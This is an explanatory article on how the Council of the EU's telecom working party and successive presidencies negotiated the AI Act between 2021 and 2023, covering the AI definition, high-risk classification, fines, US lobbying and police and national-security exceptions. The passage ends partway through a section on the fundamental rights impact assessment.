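# The Council of the EU's telecom working party and the AI Act negotiations

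## What is the Council's telecom working party, and how does it prepare a law?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few uses, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems (those used for listed purposes such as hiring or policing, or in regulated products), and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The EU's two lawmaking bodies, the elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU (where national governments sit), adopted it in 2024.

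Within the Council, the AI Act proposal went to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, a group of national officials known in Council papers as WP TELECOM. It is one of more than 150 Council working parties, which do most of the work of turning a Commission proposal into a position that governments can defend. Egendal's doctoral dissertation, *The Corridors of Power in Brussels* (2025), describes how they do this, using 62 interviews with negotiators and fieldwork inside Parliament. Egendal studied trilogues, the closed negotiations between Council, Parliament and Commission, as a general practice. The AI Act is not one of the dissertation's cases, though it appears in a quoted tweet. The study is still closely relevant because Egendal sought Council interviewees from the six presidencies that chaired the AI Act talks from the proposal to the political deal of December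 2023 (Portugal, Slovenia, France, Czechia, Sweden and Spain). The interviews are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether any interviewee worked on the Act.

### Who sits in the room

Each of the 27 governments sends a delegate, usually an attaché posted to its mission in Brussels. The member state holding the Council's rotating presidency chairs the working party for six months and is responsible for the drafts. Staff from the Council's permanent secretariat and legal service also attend, as does the Commission, which defends its proposal and usually knows it better than anyone else present. One attaché described the participants to Egendal as the presidency, a Commission that is "always very well prepared", and 26 member states. Experts in national ministries brief the attachés from home and sometimes take part themselves. Some interviewees considered these experts a separate level of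 the Council. A government with few of them is less able to argue with the Commission on technical points.

Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, sits above the working party. It meets at least weekly in two formations, and Coreper I, made up of the deputy ambassadors, handled the AI Act. The deputies deal with the output of many working parties at once (one Commission official recalled sittings of eight to ten hours), so they have little time for any single law. They take up the points the attachés could not settle and approve the mandates for talks with Parliament. The telecom ministers are at the top, and they meet in public when they legislate, while the working party and Coreper meet behind closed doors.

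Ministers cast the deciding vote, by qualified majority. A text passes if at least 15 of the 27 governments support it and they represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Four governments can block it if their countries hold more than 35 percent of the population. The working party's chair looks for consensus but knows which governments could be outvoted. A small country objecting alone can expect a polite hearing, but it has less influence than France, Germany and two others objecting together, because they could block the text.

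### From first presentation to compromise text

The Commission presented the AI Act to the working party, then chaired by Portugal, on 22 April 2021, the day after publishing it. Portugal described the next two months in a progress report of 18 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). (Most Council papers on the Act have that title, so they are easiest to tell apart by date.) On 6 May delegates went through the impact assessment, the Commission's study of costs and options. At meetings on 20 May, 28 May and 9 June, the Commission explained selected parts of the text, including the definition of an AI system and the requirements for high-risk systems. A workshop on 8 June covered the choice of a single law for all sectors, its overlap with existing law such as the data protection regulation, and the role of technical standards.

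Governments wrote down very little at this stage. Most told the presidency that the proposal was technical and cut across many ministries, and that they needed time to form a national position.

Slovenia took the chair in July and finished the article-by-article reading in eight meetings between 6 July and 16 November, according to the Council of the EU's progress report of 22 November 2021. It also held five online workshops with the same agendas as the preceding meetings, so that experts in the capitals could question the Commission directly. On 30 September it held a separate joint workshop for telecom and home affairs officials, because the rules on police use of AI concerned ministries that do not normally send anyone to WP TELECOM. Telecom ministers discussed the proposal by video for half a day on 15 October.

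On 5 October Slovenia asked the member states for written comments and drafting suggestions on the first 29 articles, and 18 replied. The other third had the chance to speak in the discussions but contributed nothing in writing to the first redraft. Slovenia used the replies and discussions to write a partial compromise text, which is a redraft that the presidency circulates for comment, and scheduled it for the meeting of 30 November. The text already dealt with the Act's scope, definitions and bans.

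A member of a commissioner's staff told Egendal that the presidency, the Council secretariat and the Commission draft the compromise text after each working party meeting, which gives the Commission a chance to "nudge the Presidency". The presidency also learns about delegations' limits outside the meeting. A secretariat official recalled delegates who read out a long, principled instruction at the microphone and came over afterwards to explain their real red line. Others reveal theirs over coffee, if someone asks. As chair, the presidency is supposed to stay neutral and never argue for its own country's position, but it knows more about everyone's limits than any other government does.

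France and then Czechia repeated the cycle of redraft and comment through 2022, until few enough disputes remained for Coreper and the ministers to take up. A presidency can then ask Coreper alone for a negotiating mandate, which is quicker and leaves more flexibility, or take the text to ministers for a "general approach", the Council's agreed position on a proposal. Ministerial backing carries more weight with Parliament. A presidency can also list a general approach among its achievements, a motive Egendal's interviewees openly acknowledged. The ministers unanimously adopted a general approach on the AI Act on 6 December 2022.

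### The trilogues of 2023

Sweden, which chaired from January to June 2023, therefore inherited a finished Council position but could not negotiate until Parliament voted on its own position on 14 June. Sweden opened the first trilogue the same day. CDT Europe (2023), the Brussels arm of a digital rights group, called it a "handshake" meeting, at which the three institutions set out their priorities and told their technical staff to start work on the entire text. Spain took over the chair on 1 July and handled the bargaining that followed.

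In a trilogue, the presidency speaks for the Council and the other 26 governments are absent. They keep control through the mandate they give the presidency beforehand and the report it gives them afterwards. On 19 July, Spain briefed the ambassadors on the previous day's trilogue, according to the Council of the EU's minutes (2023). When the presidency wants to offer Parliament something that the general approach does not allow, it tests the offer in the working party and needs a revised mandate from Coreper.

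The September round is typical. After ten technical meetings with Parliament's side, Spain consulted the working party between 12 and 20 September, then sent the ambassadors in Coreper the Council of the EU's note of 25 September 2023. A four-column table attached to the note showed the Commission's proposal, Parliament's text, the Council's text and a draft agreement. Green rows had provisional agreement at technical level, yellow rows awaited final checks by Parliament, and red rows depended on a political decision. Spain asked the ambassadors to confirm the green and yellow rows, which in its view stayed within the existing mandate, and to "indicate flexibility" on harder points. One was whether governments would drop the Council's exemption for micro and small firms from the high-risk rules on credit scoring and on pricing life and health insurance. Spain argued that the harm to a person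 does not depend on the size of the company.

The format favours the presidency, because it has already drafted the concession and delegations have little time to respond. Here they had four days between the date of the note and the Coreper meeting. In November they had three days to consider the compromise on general-purpose AI, one of the most contested parts of the law. The Council of the EU's note of 28 November 2023 set out that compromise for a decision on 1 December. The schedule can be even tighter. An attaché told Egendal that their presidency had often gone to Coreper in the morning and to the trilogue the same evening.

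The table below follows the presidency's chronology in the Council of the EU's note of 24 November 2023, with one correction. In that note Spain dated the September mandate to the 19th, which must be a slip for the 29th, the date Spain had given in October. The working party did not discuss the three disputed topics until 20 September, and the request to Coreper is dated the 25th. The AI Act note is among the papers on the meeting page, the Council of the EU's *Coreper I, 29 September 2023* (2023), and the Council of the EU's minutes (2023) list the item under Friday 29 September.

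| Trilogue | Council mandate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | General approach of 6 December 2022, unrevised | Exchange of priorities; broad mandate for technical staff |
| 18 July | Revised by Coreper on 14 July | Deal on some less controversial parts and on most of the chapter on supporting innovation |
| 2–3 October | Revised on 29 September | Deal on further less controversial parts; none on high-risk classification, the list of high-risk uses, or scope |
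| 24 October | Revised on 20 October | Deal on how to classify systems as high-risk; none on general-purpose AI, governance, bans or policing |
| From 6 December | Revised on 29 November and 1 December | Provisional agreement on the whole Act, on 8 December |

Each revision of a negotiating mandate builds on the earlier ones. By November, Spain was comparing each draft article with the general approach "as amended" by three earlier Coreper meetings, and it was asking for a fourth round of changes in two parts. The ambassadors approved the last of these changes on 1 December, as Agence Europe reported in *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*. Agence Europe also reported that some governments still doubted that the next trilogue would conclude the negotiations.

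### One provision in four columns

The rules on testing high-risk systems in real conditions are a concrete example of this process. Only the Council had proposed letting companies test an unfinished high-risk system on real people outside a "regulatory sandbox", a test scheme that a public authority supervises. The columns for the Commission and Parliament are therefore blank in these rows of the Council's note of 17 October 2023. Parliament first had to accept that such a provision should exist, and the presidency put together a set of safeguards to persuade it.

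Under the Council's text of 2022, a company had to send a test plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority did not object within 30 days, the test could run for up to 12 months. Spain's version required the authority to approve the plan, but no reply within 45 days counted as approval. It cut the maximum length of a test to six months and allowed six more if the company notified the authority and explained why it needed them.

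This is a smaller concession than it looks. An authority that never opens the file lets the test proceed under either wording, and a company that gives notice still gets its 12 months. Other changes had more bite:

- Authorities would gain the power to make unannounced inspections.
- People who withdrew from a test could have their personal data deleted.
- Police and border agencies, which the Council had excused from registering their tests, would have to enter them in a non-public part of the EU database.
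- Where asking for consent would defeat a police test, the test plan would have to explain why the people concerned would come to no harm.

The Council had required that a system's decisions could be effectively "reversed or disregarded", and Spain changed "or" to "and".

Coreper agreed to the offer on 20 October. The item was on the agenda for the trilogue four days later, but the negotiators did not settle it. In the November note, Spain proposed one more safeguard to the ambassadors, the deletion of data after any police test without consent. It asked them to accept this on condition that Parliament agreed to include the provision.

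Article 60 of the Act as adopted in 2024 keeps most of this package. The authority must approve the plan, as in Spain's October offer, and tests may last six months, with a possible extension of six more. But the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days, the period in the Council's original text and 15 days shorter than in the October offer. In countries whose law does not recognise tacit approval, the company must wait for explicit authorisation, an exception found in neither the Council's text nor Spain's offer.

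### Secrecy, leaks and access

Both progress reports and all the presidency notes described here were marked LIMITE, which restricts their distribution but does not make them classified. Officials in the EU institutions and national administrations may share a LIMITE paper among themselves but may not publish it. Any citizen can ask for it under the EU's 2001 access-to-documents regulation.

National parliamentarians can follow some of the Council's work through its documents, so one Member of the European Parliament's complaint to Egendal that they have "no idea what is going on" there is too strong. The Austrian parliament's register shows that it received the Council's note of 7 July 2023, which requested the first revised mandate, the same day. Austrian members had a week to question their government before Coreper met. They could not learn from a presidency note what their own government's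 delegate had been saying in the working party.

Other readers depended on leaks. A revised version of the July request, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is on the server of the German news outlet Table.Media, still marked LIMITE, apparently after a leak. The Council has since put the progress reports and the autumn notes on its own public document server, which helps historians but came too late for anyone who wanted to influence the mandate of 29 September.

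The General Court of the EU had ruled on this problem months before the bargaining began. In *De Capitani v Council* (case T-163/21, 25 January 2023), Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, challenged the Council's refusal to release documents from its company law working party on a pending accounting directive. The judges annulled the refusal. They held that working party documents in a legislative procedure are legislative documents, and that the Council cannot withhold them merely because the talks are preliminary or technical. It must show that disclosure would seriously harm its decision-making in a specific and foreseeable way. The ruling obliges the Council to justify refusing a request, but did not require it to publish documents during the talks, and the presidency kept marking its AI Act notes LIMITE through the autumn.

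Even the released papers often leave out which governments held which views. Portugal and Slovenia wrote of "some delegations", "several Member States" and "many delegations", and Slovenia reported how many governments had commented on the first 29 articles without naming them. Readers can use the four-column tables to date a change of wording almost to the week, but finding out which government wanted it usually requires a leaked set of comments or a position paper that the government chose to circulate.

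## How did the working party narrow the AI Act between 2021 and December 2022?

In October 2020, before the Commission had proposed any AI regulation, fourteen governments published a non-paper (an informal position paper) called *Innovative and trustworthy AI: two sides of the same coin*. They asked the Commission to use soft measures such as voluntary labels where it could, and to treat high-risk AI as the exception rather than the rule. Together, the fourteen could have blocked any text in the Council. They included Portugal, France, Czechia, Sweden and Spain, five of the six countries that later chaired the AI Act talks. The same month, Germany issued conclusions on AI and fundamental rights in the name of its presidency alone, because Poland objected to the phrase "gender equality".

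The Commission's draft of April 2021 was broader than the fourteen had wanted. It defined an AI system as software that pursues human-defined objectives using any technique listed in Annex I. The annex listed three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods; and statistics, search and optimisation. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Europe AI Act Moves Forward* (2023), critics complained that this definition covered statistical processes that few businesses would call AI. Any system intended for a use listed in Annex III was high-risk, however small its role.

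### What each presidency added

Slovenia's partial text of November 2021 covered Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes. To exclude traditional software, Slovenia counted a system as AI only if it worked out how to reach its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling", according to the Council of the EU's progress report of that month. The text also excluded AI used solely for research and development.

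Other Slovenian changes widened the law. The Commission had banned social scoring only by public authorities, and Slovenia extended the ban to companies. It also extended the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups to people vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. It added digital infrastructure and environmental protection to the high-risk list, though environmental protection was off the list by the end of 2022. The Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* found "lights and shadows" in the result.

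France redrafted everything else, Articles 8 to 85, in instalments between January and May 2022. It aimed to make the requirements for high-risk systems "less stringent or burdensome", in the words of the Council of the EU's progress report of 16 May. Under the French text, for example, a provider had to manage only the risks it could reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Parliament's negotiators later accepted that limit, and it is in the Act. France also acknowledged that some requirements conflict with each other, such as accuracy and data minimisation.

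When Czechia took over the Council presidency in July 2022, it inherited a complete draft and a short list of disputes that the earlier presidencies had not settled. It first made delegations choose how to settle these disputes. It then wrote three more compromise texts and the final version that ministers adopted as the general approach.

### The Czech options paper

On 17 June 2022, two weeks before its presidency began, Czechia circulated the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The paper set out numbered options on the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, governance, and the exclusion of national security. Czechia asked each delegation to name its preferences at the meeting of 5 July. Delegations could choose a combination of options, and the final text combined options on several points.

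**The definition.** A "large number" of member states still thought the definition too broad. Czechia offered them four choices:

- return to the Commission's wording;
- keep the French draft, which had Slovenia's "learning, reasoning or modelling";
- limit the definition to machine learning and knowledge-based approaches;
- limit it to machine learning alone.

It also asked who should be able to update the list of techniques. The Commission's draft let the Commission do so by delegated act, which governments can veto but do not draft. One alternative was to leave any change to the lawmakers. The other was to delete Annex I and limit the Commission to specifying the techniques through implementing acts, on which a committee of member states votes.

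Ministers chose the third option for the definition and the committee route for updates. The general approach, which the Council of the EU published in November 2022, defines an AI system as one that operates with "elements of autonomy" and infers how to achieve objectives using "machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge based approaches".

The Council cut the Commission's third group of techniques from the law's articles but restored most of it in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. There it described machine learning as including logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. A bank that scores borrowers with logistic regression would therefore still have counted as using AI. The clearest exclusion was for software that only executes rules written by people.

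Comments released by the Council of the EU show that one delegation had wanted to base the definition of an AI system on the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The negotiators did so in 2023. Article 3 of the Act follows the OECD's wording and names no techniques, and the Commission has no power to specify any. "Machine learning" and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" remain in recital 12, as does the exclusion of software that follows rules written only by people.

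**High-risk classification.** Some governments feared that Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, would catch harmless systems. For example, a tool that only converts job applicants' CVs to a standard format could count as recruitment AI, just like a tool that ranks the applicants. Czechia suggested three options: rely on sharper wording in the list, add general criteria against which providers would assess their own systems, or classify systems by what their output does. Under the third option, a system that took the decision itself would always be high-risk, while one that only informed a human would be high-risk if its output mattered enough to the decision. Czechia took this idea partly from guidance on medical software and thought it would be easier for providers to apply.

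The Council chose the output test, but the wording changed several times. The second Czech draft considered both the significance of the output and "the immediacy of the effect" (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence: Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*). An early version of Article 6(3) made a system high-risk if its output took effect without a human validating it (Council of the EU, *Member State comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*). The general approach omits that clause and makes every Annex III system high-risk unless its output is "purely accessory" to the action or decision at stake, and so unlikely to create a significant risk. Omitting the clause probably made little practical difference, since the output of a system that decides by itself would hardly count as purely accessory.

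One delegation also asked to delete "purely" from the "purely accessory" test, which would have exempted more systems, according to comments released by the Council of the EU. It also wanted the Commission to explain the test in guidelines rather than binding implementing acts. It lost on both points in 2022, but the final Act provides for guidelines and no longer contains the "purely accessory" test.

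The Council also edited the list of uses. It deleted police detection of deepfakes, crime analytics and checks on the authenticity of travel documents, and added critical digital infrastructure and the pricing of life and health insurance. The Act keeps all five changes. It also keeps the Commission's new power to remove uses from the list as well as add them, which Czechia had proposed as an option.

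**Governance.** Some member states doubted that national authorities had the staff and knowledge to enforce the law. The options ranged from keeping enforcement national to letting the Commission investigate companies directly in exceptional cases. The intermediate options were EU testing facilities, a central pool of experts, an emergency support mechanism and a stronger AI Board, where national representatives coordinate how they apply the law.

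The Council kept enforcement national, added testing facilities and experts, and strengthened the Board. The Commission would have chaired the Board under its own proposal. France gave the chair to a member state and added independent experts as members. The general approach kept the national chair but dropped the experts from the membership, leaving one representative per country, with the Commission attending without a vote. The Act has the same arrangement, along with testing facilities and a scientific panel of independent experts, although the panel mainly works on general-purpose AI. Direct enforcement by the Commission returned in 2023 for developers of general-purpose models.

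### How "purely accessory" became the Article 6(3) filter

Parliament's position of June 2023 also exempted harmless systems, but it did not leave the decision to the provider alone. A provider that considered its Annex III system harmless would have had to notify the national authority, which would then have had three months to object.

Spain's September 2023 compromise dropped the notification. According to the Council's note of 25 September, every Annex III system would be high-risk by default, but a provider could exempt its own system if the system met one of three criteria. The provider would have to document its reasoning and register the system in a database, and authorities could make random checks and order corrections. Spain reported one remaining difference with Parliament's negotiators, who wanted looser criteria that gave providers more freedom. This was the opposite of what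 Parliament's earlier position would suggest.

In an opinion that leaked in October, Parliament's own legal service objected to self-assessment, warning that exemptions based on developers' judgement would create legal uncertainty and conflict with the purpose of the law. The negotiators kept self-assessment anyway when they settled the issue on 24 October.

Under Article 6(3) of the Act, an Annex III system escapes if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This is close to the Council's idea of an accessory output, but a list of four cases makes it more concrete:

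- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The CV converter would probably escape and the ranking tool would not.

### Duties, fines and dates

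The Council also changed many of the practical rules. The table compares the main ones at three stages.

| Rule | Commission, April 2021 | General approach, December 2022 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | "Free of errors and complete" | The same, "to the best extent possible" | As in the Council's text, in view of the system's purpose |
| Highest fine for companies | €30 million or 6% of turnover, for banned practices and poor data governance | Same amounts, for banned practices only | €35 million or 7%, for banned practices only |
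| Highest fine for small and medium-sized firms | As for large firms | 3% of turnover | The lower of €35 million and 7% |
| Quality management in microenterprises | Required, in proportion to size | Exempt | Simplified |
| Chatbots | Tell people, unless it is obvious | Tell people, unless obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person | As in the Council's text |
| Deepfakes | Label them, with exceptions for free expression and the arts | Label them, except in evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional works | Such works need a disclosure that does not spoil them |
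| Main date of application | 24 months after entry into force | 36 months | 24 months; 36 for AI in regulated products |

A number of delegations told the Slovenian presidency in 2021 that the requirement for error-free, complete datasets was almost impossible to meet, and no later draft restored it in absolute form.

The caps on fines changed most for small firms. If a company with a turnover of €2 million used a banned practice, the Commission's draft allowed a fine of up to €30 million, because the higher of two limits applied, although authorities would have had to consider the company's size. The Council's version would have capped the fine at €60,000, and the Act caps it at €140,000.

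The Council also redistributed duties along the supply chain. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, which the Council called the "user" and the Act calls the "deployer", has fewer. Several governments thought this split too simple for products that involve many companies. The Commission's draft also made a company responsible as a provider if it changed the purpose of a system that was already high-risk, but not if it turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The Council added the second case in a new Article 23a. A retailer that converted a general text-analysis tool into a hiring filter, for example, would take on all the provider's duties. Article 25 of the Act keeps this rule and generally requires the original provider to help the new one with information and technical access.

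Deployers gained some duties. They had to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and keep the system's logs for at least six months, whereas the Commission had asked only for an appropriate period. Both rules are in the final Act.

The Commission's draft already required that people be told when emotion recognition is in use, but the Council presented this duty as "newly added" in its press release of 6 December 2022, *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022). The Council had moved the duty to a separate paragraph and added an exception for criminal investigations.

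Ministers had added an extra year before the Act would apply, but after the talks with Parliament, only AI in regulated products kept it. Governments returned to the timetable in 2026, when an amendment delayed the high-risk rules.

### What the United States asked for

The US government tried to influence the Czech drafts. In October 2022 it sent a paper to selected officials in some EU capitals and to the Commission, according to EURACTIV's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules*. The paper, *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), commented on specific articles, so readers can check many of its requests against the text that ministers adopted in December.

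Most of those requests failed. The draft exempted foreign authorities only when they used AI under international agreements on police and judicial cooperation. The US wanted the exemption to cover border agencies and less formal cooperation too, and warned that many American agencies would otherwise stop sharing information. The Council kept the narrow exemption. It also kept the rule that police could use live facial recognition only against a "specific" threat, where the US preferred "credible". The US did not get an individual risk assessment for each system, or a guaranteed place for like-minded countries in the Board's stakeholder group. The general approach also kept a grammatical slip that the US had pointed out, a reference to the critical infrastructure "of natural persons", which wrongly implies that individuals own the infrastructure.

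A few changes did move toward the US position. The September draft required technical standards to strengthen the EU's "digital sovereignty", a phrase the US wanted deleted or defined because it might justify excluding foreign products. The Council replaced it with "open strategic autonomy", which is softer but no better defined. The US had also asked that a note in a film's credits be enough to disclose a deepfake, and the Council exempted evidently creative works altogether. The US also objected to defining AI to include hand-crafted, rules-based systems. The recitals of the general approach exclude software that only follows human-written rules, but the definition still covers knowledge-based systems.

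None of this proves that the American paper influenced the draft. Czechia published its fourth draft on 19 October, covering deepfakes and high-risk classification among other subjects, according to the law firm William Fry's *Industry Impacts?*. The American paper is dated only "October", and the earliest dated report of it cited here is Open Future's note of 24 October, *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Czechia may have made some of the changes before it saw the paper. Member states had also been asking for a narrower definition on their own since 2021.

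### Unanimity and its critics

On 18 November, the ambassadors voted unanimously to send the Czech text to the ministers unchanged, and the ministers then backed it unanimously. Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitalisation, called the result "a delicate balance".

Germany voted in favour but attached a statement to the minutes, according to the Council of the EU's record. In it, Germany saw "some need for improvements" and asked for its written comments of 8 November to be considered in the talks with Parliament. The statement does not list the improvements. Unanimity therefore meant that every government could accept the text as an opening position, though at least one of the largest hoped that Parliament would help to change it.

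Business welcomed the narrowing but wanted more. A week before the vote, BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, commended the work on the definition and high-risk classification. But it was still "gravely troubled" by the Act's overall direction, which it expected to limit the use of AI in Europe.

Civil society groups had asked for nearly the opposite. In November 2021 more than a hundred organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, called for wider bans, impact assessments by the organisations that use high-risk AI, and redress for the people affected. The Council's general approach met a small part of these demands. It let anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach, and it required public bodies, except police and border agencies, to register their use of high-risk systems. It added no general duty to assess the effect on fundamental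 rights. Parliament took up that demand in 2023, and Article 27 of the Act now requires such an assessment from public bodies and some private deployers.

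## How did governments secure exceptions for police and national security?

Most of the changes described so far eased the law for companies. Governments were less willing to give up a second set, which protected police, border and intelligence agencies. In November 2023, when much of the Act was settled, Spain still reported "very limited flexibilities of the Member States" on bans.

### Interior ministries join the drafting

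The telecom attachés wrote these provisions with input from interior and justice ministries. The ministers discussed the proposal informally in July 2021, and their experts took part in Slovenia's joint workshop that September. According to the Council of the EU's progress report of November 2021, the discussion covered how the Act would affect the cost and availability of police technology, and how far it should restrict live facial recognition. Slovenia's redraft that month gave police more grounds for using live identification and let others operate it on their behalf.

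France met the same community of experts on 7 April 2022, after reworking the police provisions across the whole draft. Some delegations wanted a separate law, or at least a separate chapter, for police, migration, asylum and financial investigations. The "vast majority" preferred one set of rules for every sector, the Council of the EU reported in May. As a result, the police exceptions are hard to find, because each is in the article it qualifies. By November 2023, Spain's list of them covered nine articles. Some governments also asked France for stricter limits on police use, while others wanted looser ones.

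### The word "exclusively"

The Commission's draft excluded only AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", so a civilian intelligence agency would have had to comply. Slovenia added national security to the exclusion in 2021, reasoning that the EU treaties leave such matters to each member state. By June 2022 most governments strongly supported the exclusion, and the remaining question was its scope.

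Czechia offered four wordings in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022). Suppose a company sells a face-matching program to shops and police forces, and an intelligence agency then buys a copy.

- **Option 0** kept the existing draft, which excluded systems "developed or used exclusively" for military or national security purposes. The program would probably stay under the Act, because other customers use it for other things.
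- **Option 1** deleted "exclusively". The program might then escape altogether, since national security is one of its uses. Czechia warned that this would be ambiguous.
- **Option 2** excluded systems "placed on the market or put into service exclusively" for those purposes. This moved the test to the moment of sale or first use. The program would stay in, while a tool built for the agency would stay out.
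- **Option 3** was option 2 without "exclusively", and had the same ambiguity as option 1.

The general approach of December 2022 adopted none of these unchanged. It dropped "exclusively" but excluded systems only "if and insofar" as someone sold or used them for military, defence or national security activities. The exclusion therefore depended on each use, so the program that was exempt at the agency would be regulated when the police used it. The exclusion applied "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covered a private contractor working for the agency. A second paragraph extended the exclusion to the output of systems run outside the EU, such as a foreign company's analysis of satellite images.

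Parliament had kept the Commission's military-only wording and, in Spain's view, would not accept the Council's. In November 2023, Spain therefore kept the full exclusion for military and defence uses but proposed different wording for national security. Borrowing from the Data Act, another EU law of that year, it proposed that the AI Act should not "affect the competences of the Member States". This is weaker than saying that the Act does not apply, because a court could find that a particular rule leaves those competences intact and therefore still applies. But Spain's wording also covered "public security", which can include much ordinary policing.

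Article 2(3) of the adopted Act keeps the sentence on competences, without the words "public security". It then excludes systems where, and in so far as, they are used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments recovered the outright exclusion that Spain had been ready to give up, and Parliament got the word "exclusively" back. The exemption covers the agency's copy of the program, but not the police copy or a system that the two share for both kinds of work. The Act does not define national security, so governments have some room to decide which uses to call by that name.

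### Live facial recognition

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The Commission proposed banning police from doing this in real time in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Parliament deleted the exceptions and extended the ban beyond the police, whereas the Council had earlier sought to loosen it.

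| Rule | Commission, 2021 | General approach, 2022 | Spain's offer, November 2023 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for victims | Any crime; missing children | Same | Abduction, trafficking, sexual exploitation | Same three; missing persons |
| Preventing threats | Imminent threat to life or safety; terrorism | Threat need not be imminent; adds health and critical infrastructure | Imminent again; attacks on infrastructure only if seriously disruptive | Imminent threat to life or safety; genuine terrorist threat |
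| Finding suspects | 32 offences with a maximum sentence of at least 3 years | Adds any offence with a maximum of at least 5 years | 13 offences, at least 4 years | 16 offences, at least 4 years |
| Asking for authorisation in an emergency | During or after use | Without undue delay | Within 48 hours | Within 24 hours |

The list of offences changed several times in two months. Spain's October paper listed 16, including arson and racism. The November version dropped those two along with robbery and sabotage, and added the hijacking of ships and aircraft. In the final talks, negotiators restored robbery and sabotage and added environmental crime, which brought the total back to 16.

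The Act also allows live identification only to confirm the identity of a person the police are specifically looking for. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. Police may use the technology only if their country has passed a law allowing it, so the ban is complete in countries without such a law.

Parliament wanted to require a court order before any search of recorded footage. Spain offered only a notice to the supervisory authorities. Article 26 of the Act requires authorisation within 48 hours for a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, but exempts the first identification of a potential suspect.

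### Six questions for the ambassadors

Spain put its offers to Coreper in the Council of the EU's note of 24 November 2023. It asked the ambassadors six questions: whether they would accept

1. the extra safeguard for real-world police tests described earlier;
2. a "light" fundamental rights impact assessment;
3. a few more bans, more safeguards on live identification, and high-risk status for some uses that Parliament wanted to ban;
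4. small changes to the police exceptions;
5. the split national security text;
6. a Commission check on decisions to let systems skip the normal conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a high-risk system meets the requirements.

Parliament had proposed five new bans. Spain accepted one in full, the ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV. This was easy because delegations in the working party had shown openness to it in October. Spain also accepted a ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but did not accept one for policing or border control.

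Biometric categorisation sorts people by their bodily features. Spain proposed banning its use only for inferring political opinions, union membership, beliefs, and sex life or orientation. Even these inferences would have been lawful if the characteristic was linked to a specific crime or threat. The Act adds race to the list and replaces that exception with a vaguely worded one for police data.

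The offer on predictive policing was narrower still. The ban would have applied only where someone infringed a person's rights "based solely on the output" of a system predicting that the person would commit a crime. A police force could have avoided it by having an officer weigh other evidence too. Article 5 of the Act instead restricts the basis for the prediction itself. It bans assessing the risk that a person will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits, and exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

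Spain rejected Parliament's fifth ban, which covered most identification from recordings. It proposed to list this use as high-risk instead, along with emotion recognition and biometric categorisation outside the banned cases. Listing identification from recordings was not a new concession by the Council, since the Commission had listed it as high-risk in 2021 and the Council had kept it there.

Negotiators had already agreed on most of the older prohibitions. These cover harmful manipulation, the exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty, and social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment or to penalties in an unrelated part of life. A 2026 amendment added a ban on "nudification" apps.

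### What police may keep from view

Spain proposed to keep almost all the Council's police exceptions, arguing that police "must be able to continue to use artificial intelligence in their vital work". Its main concession was on registering high-risk systems in the EU database, which the Council had excused police and border agencies from doing. Under the November offer and the Act, these agencies must register their systems, but in a secure section closed to the public and with less information. Existing AI in the EU's large police and border databases must comply by the end of 2030.

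Other exceptions survived with little change. Police need not tell people they are using emotion recognition on them if the law permits it for criminal investigations. In an emergency, police may use a high-risk system that has not passed its conformity assessment and ask for permission during or after its use, as France had proposed in 2022. Parliament wanted a judge to approve exemptions from the assessment. Spain said the Council could not accept this and offered to restore the Commission's power to review them, which the Council had deleted. Article 46 contains both the emergency procedure and the Commission's review.

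Czechia had added a further exception in September 2022, for "sensitive operational data". It appeared in six articles, on matters such as reporting risks, monitoring products after sale and exchanging information between authorities. A police force that discovered a dangerous fault, for instance, could withhold such data when it warned the supplier. Statewatch's *Council Presidency seeks more secrecy over police use of AI technology* asked what the term meant, and whether it covered algorithms as well as data. Article 3 of the Act now defines it as operational data on fighting crime whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. An algorithm is not exempt in itself under that definition, though police would be the first to decide which data qualify. At least five of the six exceptions are in the Act.

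### The "light" impact assessment

Parliament wanted nearly every organisation that deploys a high-risk system to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The deployer would have had to give representatives of the people affected six weeks to comment. If the deployer could not find a way to mitigate the harm, it would have had to abandon the system.

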